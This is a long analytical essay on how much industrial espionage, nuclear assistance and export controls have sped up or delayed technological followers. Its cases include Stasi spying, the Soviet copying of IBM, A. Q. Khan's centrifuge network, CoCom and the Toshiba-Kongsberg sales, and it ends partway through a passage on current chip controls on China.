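Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, East Germany's total factor productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if East German industry was a third as productive as West German industry, it would have been only about 29 per cent as productive without the spying. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) reports the same result as productivity about 15 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, and values the return at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

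Smaller figures from earlier drafts still circulate, although the published article supersedes them. The effect of one standard deviation was 6.6 points in the 2016 draft and 6.9 in the 2017 paper, compared with 7.3 in the article. The 2017 paper also estimated that the West German lead would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage, while another version, summarised by the Barcelona School of Economics, put the increase at 9.5 per cent. These estimates are hard to compare with the article's because the drafts measured the size of the West German lead and the article measured the ratio of East to West.

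A gain of 15 per cent is large for this economy. According to the appendix, TFP in the average East German industry grew by about 4 per cent every three years, or roughly a quarter over the two decades. Spying would account for about half of this growth or more, on a rough calculation that ignores differences in industry size. That is possible if the rest of the economy was doing badly, but it is a reason to suspect the true gain was below 15 per cent.

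The Stasi itself estimated that espionage had saved industry about 75 million East German marks in research spending, according to the 2016 draft by Glitz and Meyersson. The economists' figure is more than a hundred times larger. Avoided research is only part of the benefit of a new technology, since a stolen process can also raise output for years, but it is still surprising that an agency with every reason to advertise its success claimed so little.

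Relatively few high-quality items produced most of the benefit, so the number of stolen files is a poor measure of how much they helped. The benefit was also larger in industries that were already close to the West German level, even though industries further behind had more to copy. This fits the idea of absorptive capacity, since a factory that already makes something similar can use a stolen improvement straight away. Better equipment and supplies in those industries may also have contributed.

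### The effect on East German research

Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, a pattern economists call crowding out, in which one activity displaces another. In the appendix's main estimate, an increase of one standard deviation in stolen information was associated with about 0.2 fewer patent applications per million euros of output, compared with averages of 0.9 in chemicals and 1.7 in electronics. An estimate based on informants who were active in 1970 shows a larger fall, with strong statistical support. The fall is larger still when the estimate is based on informants who stopped, but that result is much less certain.

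Fewer patents need not mean less research, however. A patent requires something new, and a factory that copies a Western product has nothing new to patent, even if it employs as many engineers as before. Patents were also a poor measure of useful work in East Germany. Frieling (2021), in *Innovation Under Central Planning*, found no significant link between patenting and later productivity growth in 16 industries from 1950 to 1989. He thinks the country's unusual patent system probably increased the number of applications. Espionage may therefore have crowded out some research that would have made little difference.

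The historian Kristie Macrakis argued in her 2008 history of the Stasi's technical espionage that the programme ultimately failed, because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs and because stealing took resources away from inventing. Glitz and Meyersson accept that research suffered but consider the programme a success overall. The disagreement is partly about the time period. Crowding out domestic research does most of its harm later, when the country lacks the scientists and products it would otherwise have had, but the data stop in 1989.

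East German computing shows how the apparent value of stolen technology can depend on the time span considered. Macrakis credits the spies with early successes, including the copying of the IBM 360, but argues that they ran into limits in the late 1970s and 1980s. The government wanted to make advanced memory chips, which required far more money and equipment than copying a mainframe had. Meyersson, quoted by the security news site OODA Loop, described espionage as a way to keep up but "not a strategy to become a world leader."

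### How the Soviet Union ordered Western technology

The Soviet Union made theft part of its economic planning. In 1981 and 1982 Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in the KGB directorate that collected Western technology, passed about 4,000 secret documents to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981. In 1985 the CIA described the Soviet system publicly in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*.

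Soviet ministries that made weapons sent requests for foreign technology to the Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised the defence industry. The commission chose which requests to pursue, set aside money for them and assigned them to collectors, who included the KGB, military intelligence, trade officials and allied services such as the Stasi. The ministries then reported how they had used what they received and how much it had saved them.

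In 1980 the collectors completed 1,085 of the commission's 3,617 outstanding orders. The results benefited 3,396 research projects, about three for each completed order. Most of this material seems to have gone into research that was already under way, so theft did not simply replace research in the Soviet defence industry. The industry also needed engineers who knew enough to ask for the right things. But projects that depend on such orders tend to follow the direction Western engineers have already chosen.

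The CIA report gives one of the few official Soviet estimates of time saved. The Soviet aviation and radar industries said that documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar saved them about five years of development and 35 million roubles. The estimate comes from people who knew the project, but the ministries used such reports to justify their next requests, so they had a reason to exaggerate. It also covers only the radar, which may not have been what limited how soon a new fighter could be ready.

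The orders became a weakness when Farewell's documents showed the Americans what Soviet industry lacked. Gus Weiss, a White House official at the time, later wrote that the CIA used the documents to supply faulty designs and components. According to some American accounts, sabotaged software blew up a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982, but nobody has produced good independent evidence for this. Checking everything that is stolen, as Khariton's laboratory did with the bomb, gives some protection against such tricks, but it takes up part of the time that theft is meant to save.

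Soviet industry also had trouble using genuine stolen material. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) says that Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends rather than sustained progress. In civilian factories, installing new technology also reduced production, which discouraged managers whose bonuses depended on meeting output targets.

### The decision to copy IBM

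In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to base most of its computer industry on IBM's System/360. Soviet factories made several families of computers, and programs written for one would not run on another. The System/360, announced in 1964, was a range of small and large computers that could all run the same programs. The Soviet government ordered a similar range at the end of 1967, and over the next two years officials decided to make it compatible with IBM's.

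Several leading designers objected. Sergei Lebedev, whose BESM-6 was the fastest Soviet computer, and Bashir Rameev, who had designed the Ural series, wanted to keep developing Soviet machines and to co-operate with the British company ICL. East Germany preferred IBM's design. According to Glitz and Meyersson, its specialists had acquired and taken apart more than a dozen foreign computers by 1970, including the IBM 360. By 1973 the Robotron works in Dresden was building 80 to 100 computers a year.

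Engineers reproduced the instructions that IBM's machines could carry out, so that IBM's programs would run, but built the hardware from components made in the Soviet bloc instead of copying IBM's circuit by circuit. The first Soviet model, the ES-1020, went into production in 1972, about seven years after IBM delivered its first System/360. IBM began delivering the next generation, the System/370, in the early 1970s, and Soviet equivalents followed in the late 1970s.

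These dates are the main evidence that copying kept Soviet computers behind. A follower that waits for the leader's product, studies it and then builds its own version will always be at least one development period behind. The Soviet Union seems to have been six or seven years behind in both generations. It also ended or badly underfunded most of its own lines of general-purpose computers, and a generation of its engineers spent their careers reconstructing design decisions that IBM had already made. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra later called the choice to copy IBM an American victory in the Cold War.

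Supporters of the decision also had a good argument, mainly about software. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's main operating system for the 360, estimated that it had taken about 5,000 person-years. The Soviet bloc could adapt that system, and thousands of application programs, with a small fraction of the effort. The decision also gave six countries a common standard, so a factory in Bulgaria could make disk drives for a computer from Minsk. Soviet designers had built some excellent processors, but their customers had long been short of programs, printers and disk drives.

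Soviet designs also probably would not have arrived sooner. The successor to the BESM-6, the Elbrus, was an original design for military use, and its first version took most of the 1970s to complete. Like the IBM copies, it depended on Soviet electronics factories, which struggled to make reliable chips in quantity. If chips were the bottleneck, a better architecture would have saved little time.

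Japan's experience also makes it hard to blame copying alone when a country fails to catch up. Fujitsu and Hitachi built IBM-compatible computers in the 1970s, and Hitachi pleaded guilty in 1983 to conspiring to transport stolen IBM documents. Yet by the early 1980s their best machines could compete with IBM's on speed. Both companies had strong chip factories, could buy Western equipment, and competed with each other and with IBM for customers. A follower can therefore copy the leader's architecture and still catch up if its own industry is strong enough.

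On this evidence, adopting IBM's standard probably saved the Soviet Union years of work on software, though it meant giving up some original designs. The larger mistake was neglecting original research afterwards. The Soviet Union could have used the standard in its offices and factories and still paid Lebedev's successors properly to develop something better.

### Applying the East German results elsewhere

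East Germany was very well placed to gain from industrial espionage. Its spies spoke German, could pass as West Germans and worked for an industry that had been part of the same economy as West Germany's until 1945. Western controls also cut East Germany off from most trade, foreign investment and technical exchange. A stolen blueprint is more useful to a country that cannot legally buy the machine or hire someone who knows how to build it. In a more open economy, the gain from each stolen item would probably be smaller, although better-equipped companies might put the technology to use faster.

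Crowding out could also work differently where companies compete. An East German factory had few rivals and could sell an outdated copy without losing customers. A private company that only copies may lose customers to a competitor with a newer product, so it has a stronger reason to keep its own laboratory. But it may spend less on research if it expects competitors to copy the results.

The findings about absorptive capacity and high-quality items seem the most likely to hold elsewhere, because they fit what happened in the Soviet bomb project and in Chinese aircraft development. The 13.3 per cent figure describes average productivity across industries as different as food and electronics. It cannot be converted into years saved on a weapon, because when a weapon is finished depends on the project's bottleneck.

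## Controls on nuclear materials, equipment and assistance

Producing fissile material is the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon, as Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) point out in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. A government that wants to slow a follower therefore usually gains more by delaying the follower's enrichment plant than by hiding a bomb design. Little about simple designs also remained secret after Fuchs, the Smyth Report and the Nth Country Experiment.

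### Why secrecy was not enough

The United States tried to keep its centrifuge research secret, but it could not control research abroad. Its post-war programme relied heavily on the work of Gernot Zippe, who had made centrifuges work in the Soviet Union as a prisoner of war. American intelligence officers intercepted him after his release in 1956, and he later repeated his Soviet work at the University of Virginia.

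By 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission's experts thought West Germany had the most extensive centrifuge programme in the world, and the Germans were working in the open. Documents at the National Security Archive show that the commission's director of classification worried that China might one day buy the technology on the open market. His colleagues concluded that classification could protect only the latest advances, so an international system would also need safeguards on centrifuge exports and controls on the uranium trade.

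American officials had already tried to keep centrifuges from Brazil. In 1954 Brazil secretly sent chemists to occupied West Germany to learn about the machines, but according to the National Security Archive, the occupation authorities blocked the chemists from buying any. Brazil had still bought some by the end of the decade.

### How supplier controls work

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 commits members without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that these members do not divert civilian material to weapons. But the treaty lets them enrich uranium for power stations, and a plant that fuels one commercial reactor could make enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year.

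In 1974 India exploded a bomb that used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. As Asterisk describes, the exporting countries responded by publishing a "trigger list" of nuclear items that they would sell only if the buyer accepted IAEA inspection. They also formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on guidelines for sensitive exports and then write them into their own laws.

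A company that wants to export a listed item applies to its own government for a licence. Officials check who the buyer is and what the item is for, and may ask the buyer's government for assurances. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell each other about the sales they refuse, so that a buyer refused by one country can't simply go to another. In 1992, after inspectors had seen what Iraq managed to buy, the group added a list of dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. A 2004 United Nations resolution requires every state to have export controls, though poorer states often lack the staff to enforce them.

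### Pakistan's purchases and A. Q. Khan

In January 1972, a few weeks after Pakistan lost a war with India, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto told the country's scientists that he wanted a nuclear bomb. The programme first relied on plutonium, and France agreed to sell Pakistan a plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. France stopped deliveries in 1978 under American pressure, but by then Pakistan had another route to a bomb.

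Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working for a Dutch engineering firm in 1972. The firm did research for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a consortium that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had set up to enrich uranium for power stations. In 1974 Khan spent about two weeks at Urenco's plant in Almelo, translating German documents on a new centrifuge. After India's test he wrote to Bhutto and offered to help. He copied centrifuge designs, left for Pakistan in December 1975, and was running his own enrichment laboratory the following year. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

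He also knew which European companies made the parts. In the late 1970s Pakistan bought thousands of hardened steel tubes from the Netherlands, valves and gas-handling equipment from Switzerland, a plant for processing uranium from West Germany and special power supplies from Britain. Much of this was legal, because the control lists at the time covered complete nuclear equipment better than they covered parts. A British member of parliament asked about the power supplies in 1978, and the government restricted their export later that year, after a first batch had left.

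Even with blueprints and parts, Pakistani engineers had to get thousands of centrifuges to run together without breaking, make the uranium gas to feed them, and find substitutes when foreign companies stopped selling. A separate organisation, the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, worked on the weapon.

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) reports that China also gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design between 1981 and 1986. Experienced Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working, which gave Pakistan access to skills that Khan could not have copied at Almelo.

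Khan's laboratory said it first enriched a little uranium in 1978, and it was producing weapon-grade material by the early 1980s. Kroenig dates the first assembled weapon to 1990, while other accounts put it a few years earlier. Pakistan first tested one in May 1998, two weeks after India tested again.

Comparing Pakistan with Brazil gives a rough estimate of how much time the theft saved. Brazil's navy began a centrifuge programme around 1979 without Khan's files and first enriched uranium in 1982. Pakistan reached the same point about two years after Khan's return, so the stolen designs may have saved about a year on the first successful experiment. They probably saved Pakistan more than that, because Brazil had a much stronger industry. The comparison does not show how much time the files saved on the full plant, where Pakistan also had Chinese help.

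Khan later used his purchasing network to sell centrifuge technology. Iran received its first blueprints and parts in 1987. Iraq turned him down because it suspected a sting operation. Libya and North Korea became customers in the 1990s. Kroenig argues that Pakistan's government sponsored these transfers, since heads of state and army chiefs supported them. The network lost its Libyan customer after Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts in 2003, and Khan confessed on television the next year.

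### Kemp's argument that controls no longer prevent enrichment

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the physicist and former State Department adviser R. Scott Kemp argued that almost any state could now build basic centrifuges without foreign assistance or controlled materials. The technology dates from the 1960s and has hardly changed, while ordinary manufacturing has improved everywhere. He thinks the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

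Kemp compared modern centrifuges with the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which employed 12,000 people at its peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes his estimate that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year, perhaps for as little as $20 million.

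Kemp's main evidence is historical. He studied about twenty national programmes and, as he told MIT News in *3 Questions*, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He also used formerly secret American and British government studies. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of 20 states had built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) puts the figure at 14 countries out of 21 programmes and describes them as needing only minimal technical and human resources.

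The countries that succeeded alone include Italy and Sweden, which already had industrial economies and good engineers, so they are weaker evidence of what a poor country could do. Many of these states also stopped at a modest capability, and running a few machines in a laboratory is much easier than running a plant for years. American experts around 1960 expected less advanced countries to need outside help and to have trouble hiding a plant. According to Kemp, this was true then but later stopped being true.

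People have also expected this spread before. In Time's *Atoms at Retail*, from about the same period, Senator Albert Gore warned that centrifuges had put weapons material within reach of "not just a few but of many nations." Few of those nations went on to make any. This fits Kemp's view that most governments stop short for political reasons. He wants policy to concentrate on why states want the bomb.

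Kemp does not propose abolishing controls. As Jenkins notes, he accepts that they force a state to develop its own machines and spend time finding faults, and that they can keep it from building high-performance machines. He also thinks controls remain useful against other ways of making fissile material. They most hinder governments that are bad at running research, and he gives Libya and possibly Iraq as examples.

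Controls can also expose a programme. A centrifuge plant is small, uses little power and can look like any other factory, so Wood and colleagues consider it impractical to find one from a distance unless its location is already known. But foreign orders leave evidence, which is how the British parliament came to discuss Pakistan's power units. The warning may still come late. Iran bought from Khan's network and kept its enrichment programme secret for more than fifteen years, until an opposition group revealed it in 2002. A state that took Kemp's advice on what is possible and made everything at home would leave even less evidence, so strict controls may push the most capable followers towards programmes that are slower but harder to detect.

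### What the statistics show about foreign help

Kroenig tested whether nuclear assistance makes a state more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He counted only "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with designing or building weapons, supplies of significant amounts of weapon-grade material, or help with plants that could make such material. His data cover 156 states from 1945 to 2000, with one observation per state per year.

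He used a hazard model, which estimates how a factor changes the chance that a state without nuclear weapons acquires them in a given year. Sensitive assistance raised that chance by 711 per cent, making it about eight times as high. Among the 18 states with active weapons programmes, the increase was 338 per cent. This comparison is fairer because suppliers tend to help governments that already want a bomb.

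Industrial capacity had a much larger effect. A state that made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had about 31 times the risk of a similar state without that capacity. This fits the evidence on absorptive capacity, though the measure is too crude to separate the effect of skilled engineers from the effects of an industrial country's other resources.

Kroenig's result depends on very few cases. Of the twelve states that received sensitive assistance, only China, Israel and Pakistan had weapons by 2000. The result remains statistically significant if he leaves out any one of the three, but he reports in a footnote that it does not if he leaves out two. His coding of Egypt is also debatable. He lists it as receiving French help in 1980, but in his case studies he uses it as an example of a state that failed because it could not get substantial help.

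His dates also give a rough idea of speed. North Korea tested after his data end, but he gives both of its dates.

| Recipient | Supplier | First sensitive help | First weapon or test | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Soviet Union | 1958 | 1964 | 6 |
| Israel | France | 1959 | 1967 | 8 |
| North Korea | Pakistan | 1997 | 2006 | 9 |
| Pakistan | France, then China | 1974 | 1990 | 16 |

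North Korea's first bomb used plutonium from its own reactor, so Pakistan's help with enrichment does not explain it. None of the other eight recipients is known to have built a weapon.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 agreements on peaceful nuclear co-operation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete one, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk. His dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, explains that civilian help creates a nuclear bureaucracy and a body of trained people, which makes a government more willing to try to build weapons.

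Kroenig found something close to the opposite of Fuhrmann's result. He tested whether a state had ever received help to build a reactor, and the effect was negative in every model and sometimes statistically significant. He suggests that governments may have accepted reactors in exchange for giving up weapons. Fuhrmann's measure was different and covered a broad set of agreements. Both results could be right if civilian help trains people but also ties a government to suppliers who can punish it.

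The political scientist Nicholas Miller similarly argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that an energy programme gives a state more skills, but also attracts attention and gives the state more to lose from sanctions. *Supply to Deny* also argues that studies like Fuhrmann's overlook how nuclear supply has supported non-proliferation.

None of these statistics is very reliable. Governments hide weapons programmes, so researchers disagree about when the programmes began and ended, and only about ten states have ever built nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* warns that recoding a few events can change the findings.

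### How help can slow a programme

Alexander Montgomery considered foreign help less valuable than Kroenig did. In 2005 he argued that states supplied by networks like Khan's would still struggle without the tacit knowledge that comes from long experience. In a later chapter, "Stop Helping Me", he argued that assistance can even impede a nuclear programme.

When a government treats a purchase as a substitute for learning, it may drop a simpler method that its own engineers understand, then find that it can't repair or adjust what it has bought. Libya is the clearest example. It bought centrifuge technology and a weapon design from Khan's network, but much of the equipment was still in boxes when it gave up the programme in 2003. Iran did better, but it tested its first complete group of linked centrifuges only in 2006, nineteen years after the first blueprints arrived. It had suspended the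 work for part of that time under diplomatic pressure.

These cases do not necessarily contradict Kroenig, who asked whether aided states were more likely to succeed on average. Aid could raise the average chance of success even if a few badly run programmes would have done better with less of it. Libya might have failed even without Khan's help, so its failure is weak evidence that his help made things worse.

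In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Jacques Hymans mainly blamed political leaders for the failures and delays of later nuclear weapons projects. By his count, every dedicated weapons project that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later succeeded, and those took about seventeen years. If technology were the main obstacle, the later projects should have been faster, since they had more information and better tools available.

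Hymans thinks many of the later projects belonged to governments whose ruler governed through personal loyalty and could overrule any institution. Such a ruler appoints favourites, sets impossible deadlines and punishes people who report problems. Scientists then hide their failures or work to please the ruler, and the project keeps changing direction. Iraq, his main example of failure, spent billions of dollars between 1981 and 1991 trying several enrichment methods, including centrifuges, lasers and chemical processes.

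Controls and outside pressure could also explain part of the slowdown, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group followed a few years later. Several capable countries also gave up weapons work around then, which left a higher proportion of badly governed states still trying. Hymans explains well why Iraq did badly with the money and equipment it had, but his averages can't show how much of the delay came from mismanagement.

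Stalin's nuclear project is a difficult case for Hymans's argument, because few rulers have frightened their scientists more. But Stalin mostly let the physicists decide scientific questions, which is the kind of professional independence Hymans considers important.

### Soviet help to China

China received more help than almost any other nuclear state, but lost it halfway through its bomb program. Mao decided to build a bomb in January 1955. In October 1957 the Soviet Union secretly promised him a sample weapon and technical data. From 1958 it sent key parts for a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou and a plutonium plant at Jiuquan, and it trained Chinese technicians. Kroenig writes that the Soviet Union supplied the parts partly because it feared an American attack on China after the 1958 crisis over Taiwan.

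The Soviet and Chinese governments soon quarrelled, and Khrushchev was also discussing a nuclear test ban with the Americans. In June 1959 Moscow told Beijing that it would not send the sample bomb. It withdrew its experts in the summer of 1960, and many took their documents with them. The Chinese named their first bomb "596" after the month of the refusal.

By then most of the equipment for Lanzhou had arrived. Chinese engineers finished the plant without the experts, and it produced highly enriched uranium in January 1964. China tested a uranium bomb on 16 October 1964. Its physicists had a theoretical design by 1963, so fissile material was probably the bottleneck. The plutonium reactor at Jiuquan had received much less equipment before the break and did not start until 1966.

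The gap between the two sites suggests that the Soviet equipment saved China at least two years in producing fissile material. This estimate is rough because the Chinese also gave Lanzhou priority after the experts left. France, a richer country that had to develop enrichment without its allies' help, began its plant around 1960 and did not have highly enriched uranium until 1967.

Soviet help with the design was less useful. In 1958, visiting specialists had described a bomb to Chinese officials, who took notes. When Deng Jiaxian's group of physicists later checked an important figure from the notes, they got a different answer. They repeated the work nine times over many months before a colleague, Zhou Guangzhao, showed that the original figure could not be right. The mistake delayed them, but Chinese accounts describe the calculations as the training that turned a young group into weapons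 designers.

According to Hymans, China succeeded partly because officials such as Marshal Nie Rongzhen protected the scientists from the worst of Mao's politics. The programme continued through the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, although the government considered cancelling it in 1961. On 17 June 1967, seven years after the last Soviet expert left, China tested a hydrogen bomb of about three megatons.

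## Export controls on industrial technology

A centrifuge rotor has few uses outside a uranium plant, but a milling machine that can shape a submarine's propeller can also shape parts for a power station. A government that stops selling such dual-use machines also gives up civilian trade, and has to persuade every other country that makes them to do the same.

A factory that can't import a machine has to manage with an older one, pay a smuggler, or wait for a domestic manufacturer to build it. All of these take time, and if the leading country keeps improving its technology, the country under controls may still be behind when it succeeds. As with nuclear materials, the controls delay the weapon itself only if the missing machine was the bottleneck.

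Controls can fail in three ways. Goods leak out through smugglers, false paperwork and companies set up to hide the real buyer. Foreign suppliers sell goods that the leader's own companies are barred from selling. Controls also give the follower a stronger reason to build its own machines. Suppose an imported machine turns out 90 good chips in every 100 and a domestic one turns out 60. No chipmaker would choose the domestic machine, so its designers would never learn what goes wrong when it runs in a real factory. When export controls block the imported machine, the designers gain customers they can learn from.

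### CoCom

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It began work in Paris in January 1950 and closed in 1994. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. CoCom kept three lists of restricted goods, covering atomic energy, munitions and dual-use products such as computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools.

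According to *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989), CoCom made all its decisions unanimously, but no treaty bound its members. A government that wanted to sell a restricted item had to ask for an exception, and any other member could veto it. Each country enforced the rules with its own customs officers and police. CoCom had a permanent staff of about a dozen and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year.

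A 1976 case shows how a foreign supplier could defeat export controls. The Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then reversed its decision because a French company was already selling similar presses there. But France had never asked CoCom for permission and would not admit to the sales, so CoCom rejected the American application. Cyril Bath lost the order although it had followed the rules, and the Soviet Union still got presses from the French company.

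The lists also tended to grow. In 1976 a Pentagon task force argued for controlling the know-how needed to design and make products, rather than just the products. This was sensible because a country trying to catch up depends heavily on skill, but civilian and military factories use the same know-how. In 1987 the National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* estimated that as much as half of American non-military manufactured exports needed some kind of special licence, and quoted a customs officer stationed abroad who said, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs."

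In the 1970s, when relations with Moscow were better, CoCom members requested thousands of exceptions a year. One allowed the American company Bryant Grinder to sell machines for making precision ball bearings, a sale that probably helped Soviet engineers improve missile guidance. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, members agreed to stop making exceptions for the Soviet Union, and in 1982 CoCom held its first ministerial meeting in 25 years.

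### How much CoCom delayed the Soviet Union

The best-known estimate comes from Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls and wrote in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) cite this figure in *Hard Then, Harder Now* but doubt that anyone can separate the effect of the controls from the failings of the Soviet economy. Mountain was also judging his own programme, and he did not estimate how much of the lead the controls had caused.

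Later official estimates differ even on the size of the gap. The Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. In 1986 the CIA put the Soviet lag in semiconductors at eight to nine years. The American diplomat Darrow Godeski Merton points out in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* that the CIA thought export controls were only "possibly" a cause of the lag and put more blame on Soviet production and management.

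There is better evidence that controls made Western technology more expensive. According to the National Academies panel, Soviet buyers paid at least twice the market price for illegal goods. The panel concluded that controls raised costs but rarely stopped a determined buyer, and it did not know whether they had delayed any Soviet weapon. About 70 per cent of the targeted Western items that the Soviet Union obtained were under some form of control, both in the late 1970s and in the stricter early 1980s. This figure is weak evidence that enforcement failed, because collectors concentrated on things that Soviet ministries could not simply buy.

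The Pentagon also sponsored a study of the value of export controls. Its experts selected 79 important cases from about 2,000 licence applications and estimated that approving them would have saved the Soviet Union $6.6–13.3 billion over 13 years. They did not check whether Soviet buyers could get the same technology elsewhere or use it. The panel asked for the supporting data but did not receive it.

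Soviet organisations often made little use even of machines they had bought legally. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, and a 1975 survey found that 85 per cent of design offices still copied drawings by hand. Because legally imported photocopiers could sit idle for years, much of the Soviet lag would probably have remained without any embargo. CoCom may have lengthened the lag in electronics by a few years, but nobody has shown that it had a larger effect.

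### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In the most famous breach of CoCom's rules, the Soviet Union's main obstacle was probably a lack of accurate machines. The American spy John Walker had told Moscow that the US Navy was tracking Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make quieter propellers, so in 1981 a Soviet trading organisation with KGB links ordered four better machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, for about $17 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that guided the machines.

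CoCom banned the sale of machines that could move a cutting tool along more than two axes at once. Toshiba's machines had nine axes, but the company told Japanese officials that they had two and that a civilian plant in Leningrad would use them. They went to a shipyard there instead. Wrubel reports that Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to install them. Two were in place by December 1983, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), and a second order of four smaller machines was working by late 1984. The public learned of the sales only in 1987.

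One Pentagon official said the sale had advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years, and that countering this would cost the United States $25–30 billion. Other estimates of the damage ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody had a reliable way to calculate it. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* (1988) reported that American officials also contradicted one another about whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale.

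Toshiba claimed that the Soviet Union already had French equipment for the job. A Norwegian inquiry, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, found that French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. Some of these machines helped make submarine propellers. If they were good enough, the Toshiba sale may have saved the Soviet navy much less than seven years. The case is strong evidence that CoCom's controls failed to stop some sales, but it gives little support to any particular estimate of the time saved.

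Japan banned Toshiba Machine from trading with communist countries for a year. The time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had passed, so a court convicted the company and two executives only for supplying parts and software after the sale. It fined the company about $15,700 and gave the executives suspended sentences.

### The satellite controls of 1999

Controls can also take business from the leading country's companies, which then have less money for research. American satellite makers are the usual example. In the 1990s two of them helped China investigate rocket failures that had destroyed the companies' satellites, and congressional investigators concluded that the advice could also improve Chinese missiles. In 1999 Congress moved commercial satellites onto the State Department's list of weapons. From then on, American companies needed a weapons licence to sell satellites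 and many satellite parts, even to close allies.

A European manufacturer responded by designing satellites without controlled American components, and China launched several of them. The American share of the world market for commercial satellites fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005, which Merton blames on the controls.

The controls probably caused only part of the loss in market share. The comparison starts four years before the law took effect, so some of the loss may have come earlier. Demand also collapsed after the telecommunications bust of about 2001, and European manufacturers had become stronger competitors. Customers order only a couple of dozen large communications satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts can change market share substantially. In a 2007 Commerce Department survey, American space companies attributed about $2.35 billion in lost foreign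 sales between 2003 and 2006 to the controls. The companies knew their customers, but they were also lobbying for looser rules.

The American share later recovered to about half. Merton attributes this mainly to policies that encouraged commercial space companies, not to changes in export rules. By the same reasoning, other causes may also have contributed to the earlier fall.

### The machines denied to China

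The current controls on chipmaking equipment are much harder to evade than CoCom's, because few companies can make the machines. A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Dutch government has never let it deliver one to China. The previous generation uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nanometres.

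In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences for equipment going to Chinese factories that make advanced processors or memory chips, and generally refused them. It also barred Americans from helping those factories. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of some of their own machines in 2023, after American pressure. The United States widened its rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024, when it added 24 types of equipment and claimed control over more foreign products made with American technology.

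Chinese companies used the gaps between these steps to stockpile. In the first half of 2024 they accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales, almost all of it older equipment that they could still buy legally. The network of buyers is also hard to police. Lind and Mastanduno report that American officials told researchers a shell company could take days to set up and years to uncover. ASML has accused a former employee of stealing information about its technology, and he later worked for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company.

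China can also retaliate in a way the Soviet Union could not. In spring 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of chip-design software to China. By August it had lifted the restriction, reportedly in return for Chinese exports of critical minerals.

### What SMIC and Huawei have made

Huawei's phones give a good measure of the delay, because the company designed their chips both before and after it lost its foreign supplier. In October 2020 it launched a phone with a 5-nanometre chip made by TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer. (These labels name generations of technology and no longer measure any part of the chip.) American rules had just stopped TSMC from making more. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. TSMC had made 7-nanometre chips for Huawei in 2018, so SMIC was five years behind.

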